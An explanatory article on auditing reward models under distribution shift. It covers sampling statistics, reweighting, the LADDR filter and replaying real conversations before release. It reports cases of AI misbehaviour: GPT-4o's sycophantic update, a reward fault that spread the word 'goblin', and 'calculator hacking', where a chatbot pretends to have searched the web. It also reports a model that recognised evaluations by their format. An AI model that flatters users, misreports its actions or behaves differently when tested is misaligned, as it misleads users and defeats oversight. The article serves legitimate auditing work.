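Robot logs record a real camera frame after each step, which the auditor can compare with the world model's prediction without collecting more data. But the logs contain only the actions that the policy chose. If a planner rejects a push because the world model wrongly predicts failure, the push never appears in the logs. Best-of-n sampling has the same gap, since users see only the answer that the reward model scored highest. To find these errors, the auditor has to try some of the rejected actions or have people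 judge some of the rejected answers.

### Testing for a shift

A classifier can test for any kind of difference between the audit set and deployment inputs. The auditor takes equal numbers of inputs from each and trains a classifier on half of them to tell the two sources apart. If both sources have the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy on the other half will be about 50%, and with 1,000 inputs in that half, it would exceed 52.6% only 5% of the time.

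The accuracy also gives a minimum size for the shift:

total variation distance ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 60% implies a distance of at least 20%, apart from sampling error. An accuracy near 50% is only weak evidence that the distance is small, because a better classifier might still find a difference. The inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to real use are worth reading, because they show what the audit set lacks.

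Williams and colleagues ran a similar test by asking a language model whether each conversation was real or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each standard evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested it relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions. The evaluations therefore looked very different from real use, but this doesn't show whether a reward model would make more mistakes on one than on the other.

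### Why a shift need not mean more errors

A shift changes how often each kind of input occurs. If the model's error on each input stays the same, a shift of 20% can change the overall error rate by up to 20 percentage points in either direction, or leave it unchanged. If users started typing their questions in capital letters, for example, a classifier would easily detect the shift, but a reward model that ignores capitals would be as accurate as before.

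*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a model that classifies tumours in tissue images. Images from two new sites differed greatly from those at the original site, but the model's performance fell substantially at only one of them. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises shift detectors for raising false alarms over harmless changes, like the one at the other site, and proposes tracking disagreement between models instead. As with ensembles of reward models, this would miss any error that the models share.

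A harmful shift can also be too small for a general classifier to detect. Suppose a region where the reward model is usually wrong grows from 0.1% of use to 1%. The best possible classifier would be right only 50.45% of the time, and a test on 1,000 inputs would miss the change about nine times in ten. Counting the inputs in that region would work much better, because a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten instead of one.

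### How much use falls in each region

If the rule for a region is a piece of code, the auditor can run it on every logged input. A region defined by meaning needs a person or a language model to apply the definition, and even a few false positives can greatly inflate the count of a rare region. Suppose a language model recognises 90% of the inputs in a region and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If the region receives 0.1% of use, the model flags 1.09% of use, which is 11 times too high. The auditor can measure both rates on inputs that people have checked, then correct the count:

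true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. For rare regions, a small error in the false-positive rate can change this estimate a lot. If the rate were really 0.9%, the same count would give a share of 0.21%.

### Sampling inside and outside the flagged regions

Suppose the auditor checks n random inputs and finds no failures. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p for which

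(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If n independent checks find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so 300 checks give a limit of about 1%. That still allows up to 10,000 failures per million uses, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* to calculate that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

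These limits apply to the sampled population as a whole. A region that accounts for 0.1% of use will have about three cases in a random sample of 3,000, and about 5% of such samples will have none. A model that is wrong on 30% of the region would still get three out of three cases right about a third of the time. The auditor therefore has to sample the region deliberately.

Suppose an audit flagged two regions of a reward model, and the auditor now spends 3,000 checks on answer pairs from real use (the numbers are invented):

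| Part of the map | Share of use | Pairs checked | Wrong choices | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged: long answers with headers | 5% | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Flagged: legal questions | 0.1% | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Not flagged | 94.9% | 2,400 | 24 | 1% |

The model was wrong on 120 of the 3,000 pairs, or 4%, but that overstates its error in use because the sample contains far too many flagged pairs. Weighting each error rate by its share of use gives

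0.05 × 30% + 0.001 × 2% + 0.949 × 1% = 2.5%

One more error among the unflagged pairs would raise this estimate about as much as 120 more errors among the legal questions. The 300 legal checks therefore barely affect the overall estimate, but they test whether the map is right about legal questions.

In this case the auditor needs to revise the map but can keep the rule for long answers. The error rate on legal questions is probably below about 4%, so the auditor can remove the flag on them if the tolerance is 5%. Only the 24 unflagged errors can reveal a region missing from the map. If 15 of them are among the 100 unflagged pairs that contain tables, the auditor can propose a rule for tables and test it on fresh pairs.

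For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest the same kind of deliberate sampling and correction. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million.

### Inputs missing from the audit set

An auditor can also reuse labelled inputs from the original audit by reweighting them to match real use, as in conformal prediction under a known shift. If the auditor trained the shift classifier on equal numbers from each source and it gives an input a probability q of coming from real use, the weight is

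w = q / (1 − q)

An input with q = 0.75 counts three times.

Reweighting still can't make up for inputs that the audit set lacks. Suppose 5% of prompts are in Swahili, the audit set contains none, and the weighted error rate on the other 95% is 2%. The reweighted estimate is 2%, but the true rate could be from 1.9% (if the model is right on every Swahili prompt) to 6.9% (if it is wrong on all of them). The auditor can spot the gap if the classifier gives the Swahili prompts a q close to 1, but only new reference outcomes can narrow the range.

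Williams and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Old conversations may not trigger failures that come with abilities a new chatbot has but its predecessor lacked.

### LADDR, a filter for unfamiliar inputs

Some systems can't wait for new reference outcomes and have to decide immediately whether to use a prediction. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, published by Idaho National Laboratory, describe a filter for this called LADDR (Laplacian distributed decay for reliability). It scores a new input by its scaled distance D from the nearest training example:

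relative reliability = e^(−2D)

An input that exactly matches a training example scores 1. For each measured quantity, the user controls how quickly the score falls by choosing an "extrapolation diameter", the width over which the score stays above 0.2. Suppose the nearest training example has a value of 0.50 and the diameter is 0.36. An input of 0.55 scores 0.64, and one of 0.60 scores 0.41. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system uses the prediction for the first input but rejects the prediction for the second and switches to a backup.

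Chen and colleagues tested LADDR on a neural network that predicts the peak fuel temperature in a simulated nuclear reactor after a coolant pump slows down. The training data came from simulations in which the pump kept at least 51.6% of its normal speed. One test set came from the same simulations, and the other from more severe failures in which the speed fell to between 0% and 38.7%. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10 °C of the simulated temperature.

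| | Familiar failures | More severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 635 | 400 |
| Correct predictions rejected | 931 | 3,783 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |
| Share of accepted predictions that were wrong | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Share of correct predictions rejected | 6.3% | 35.5% |

Without the filter, 24% of the predictions for familiar failures and 27% of those for severe failures were wrong, so LADDR removed most of the errors in both sets. But it rejected half of the predictions for severe failures, and more than half of those it rejected were correct. These unfamiliar cases are another example of a large shift that raised the network's error rate only slightly.

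The user has to balance accepting wrong predictions against rejecting correct ones. When Chen and colleagues tuned the diameters so that LADDR accepted no wrong predictions in the training scenarios, it rejected 10.5% of the correct ones. When they tuned them so that it accepted every correct prediction, 11.6% of the accepted predictions were wrong.

These results may not carry over to a good predictor, because Chen and colleagues deliberately used a poor one. The training examples in LADDR include both inputs and the fuel temperature, so the filter can detect a predicted temperature that differs from those of nearby examples. A well-trained network would rarely make that mistake. The test also used only three quantities, all from a simulator, and distance predicts error much less reliably for camera images. *Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions* (Manavi, Chen and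 Paglioni, 2024) proposes adjusting the distance measure for how much each quantity varies.

### Two reward faults that reached users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not detect the problem.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI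 released the update.

The updated chatbot validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

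The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which were also part of the reward. An answer that flattered the user could therefore do well on both. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI describes its assessment as early and gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs signal.

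OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious fault with better measurements. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. Usage grew further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

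Guided by usage data, OpenAI then compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same training tasks that didn't. The fault was in the reward signal for the Nerdy style, which tended to score outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

The reward applied only to the Nerdy style, but a third of the mentions came from other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. An auditor who checked only conversations where the faulty reward applied would have missed part of its effect. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and learned the habit too.

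### Replaying real conversations before release

An auditor can look for such faults before users encounter them. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased chatbot write the next answer. A language model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the chatbot's release, they used the same grader to measure how often each kind occurred.

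When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the chatbot uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2.

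Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real one. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues describe calculator hacking as a form of reward hacking. GPT-5.1 was the first model to do it, and they found that a replay would have revealed the behavior before the model reached users.

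The study tested chatbots' behaviour, not a reward model's scores. An auditor could use the same replay to generate the answers that a reward model will have to score under a new policy, then ask people to judge a sample of them that includes the highest-scoring ones.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A reward model scores an answer immediately, but the answer's consequences may take days to appear. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the chatbot wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code, lost all their data and complained. Another user might never have returned to the conversation, which would then have contained no sign of the data loss.

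Sheahan had language models search for conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, so they are a useful place to look for failures. But the search would tend to miss failures that users enjoy, such as flattery.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and these received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its value judgements against their own values, partly because those signs often included expressions of regret. It stayed above average when users had come to believe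 something false, perhaps because they hadn't noticed. Thumbs ratings are therefore a poor reference outcome for this kind of harm.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model by having it choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts. Its choices did not substantially change the rate of answers that could cause these distortions. The prompts were synthetic and selected to provoke such answers, so the test doesn't show how often the reward model favours them in real use.

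*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that determining whether a shift has reduced a model's performance requires either labels or further assumptions. Missing outcomes widen the possible range of error just as missing inputs do. If an auditor samples 1,000 uses, never learns the outcome of 200, and finds 16 failures among the rest, the failure rate in the sample is between 1.6% and 21.6%. The auditor can narrow this range by contacting a random sample of the users whose outcomes are missing.

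### Users and policies that change the inputs

The inputs may have changed by the time late outcomes arrive. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the share of flagged conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the subjects where they were most common. They could not determine whether the cause was new models, different users or greater willingness to confide in a chatbot. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the chatbots' instructions may explain some of this. They suggest that replaying only the most recent conversations may improve forecasts.

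Policies also change their own future inputs. OpenAI describes a loop in which a chatbot's rewarded answers become training data for later versions, and it found "goblin" and "gremlin" in many of the examples used to train GPT-5.5. A map should therefore state which policy and dates it covers, and each new policy needs a new check.

Frequent checks multiply false alarms, just as testing many perturbations does. With an independent test every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead uses a continuous test with a controlled false-alarm rate. It defines a shift as harmful when

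average error so far > original error + tolerance

This ignores shifts that do no harm, but it doesn't identify the cause of a harmful one. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same shift can come from a real change in the population or from a fault in the data pipeline. If a robot's camera images become darker, the workshop may have new lighting or the lens may be dirty. Their method reproduces each kind of change on older data with known labels to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would help. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

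### Privacy limits on outside auditors

Outside auditors usually can't see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new answers in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the models' rates of misbehaviour with those in private ChatGPT data.

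The predicted rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected to tool use and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, and reweighting them can't add the missing longer tasks.

An outside auditor could instead send the developer the rules for each region, have the developer run them on private data, and receive only the counts. This protects users' privacy, but the auditor has to trust the developer's sampling and can't read the unflagged failures that might reveal a missing region. Sheahan and Carroll recommend that developers check public datasets from consenting users against the developers' own private data, so that outsiders know which kinds of failure they can predict from each dataset.
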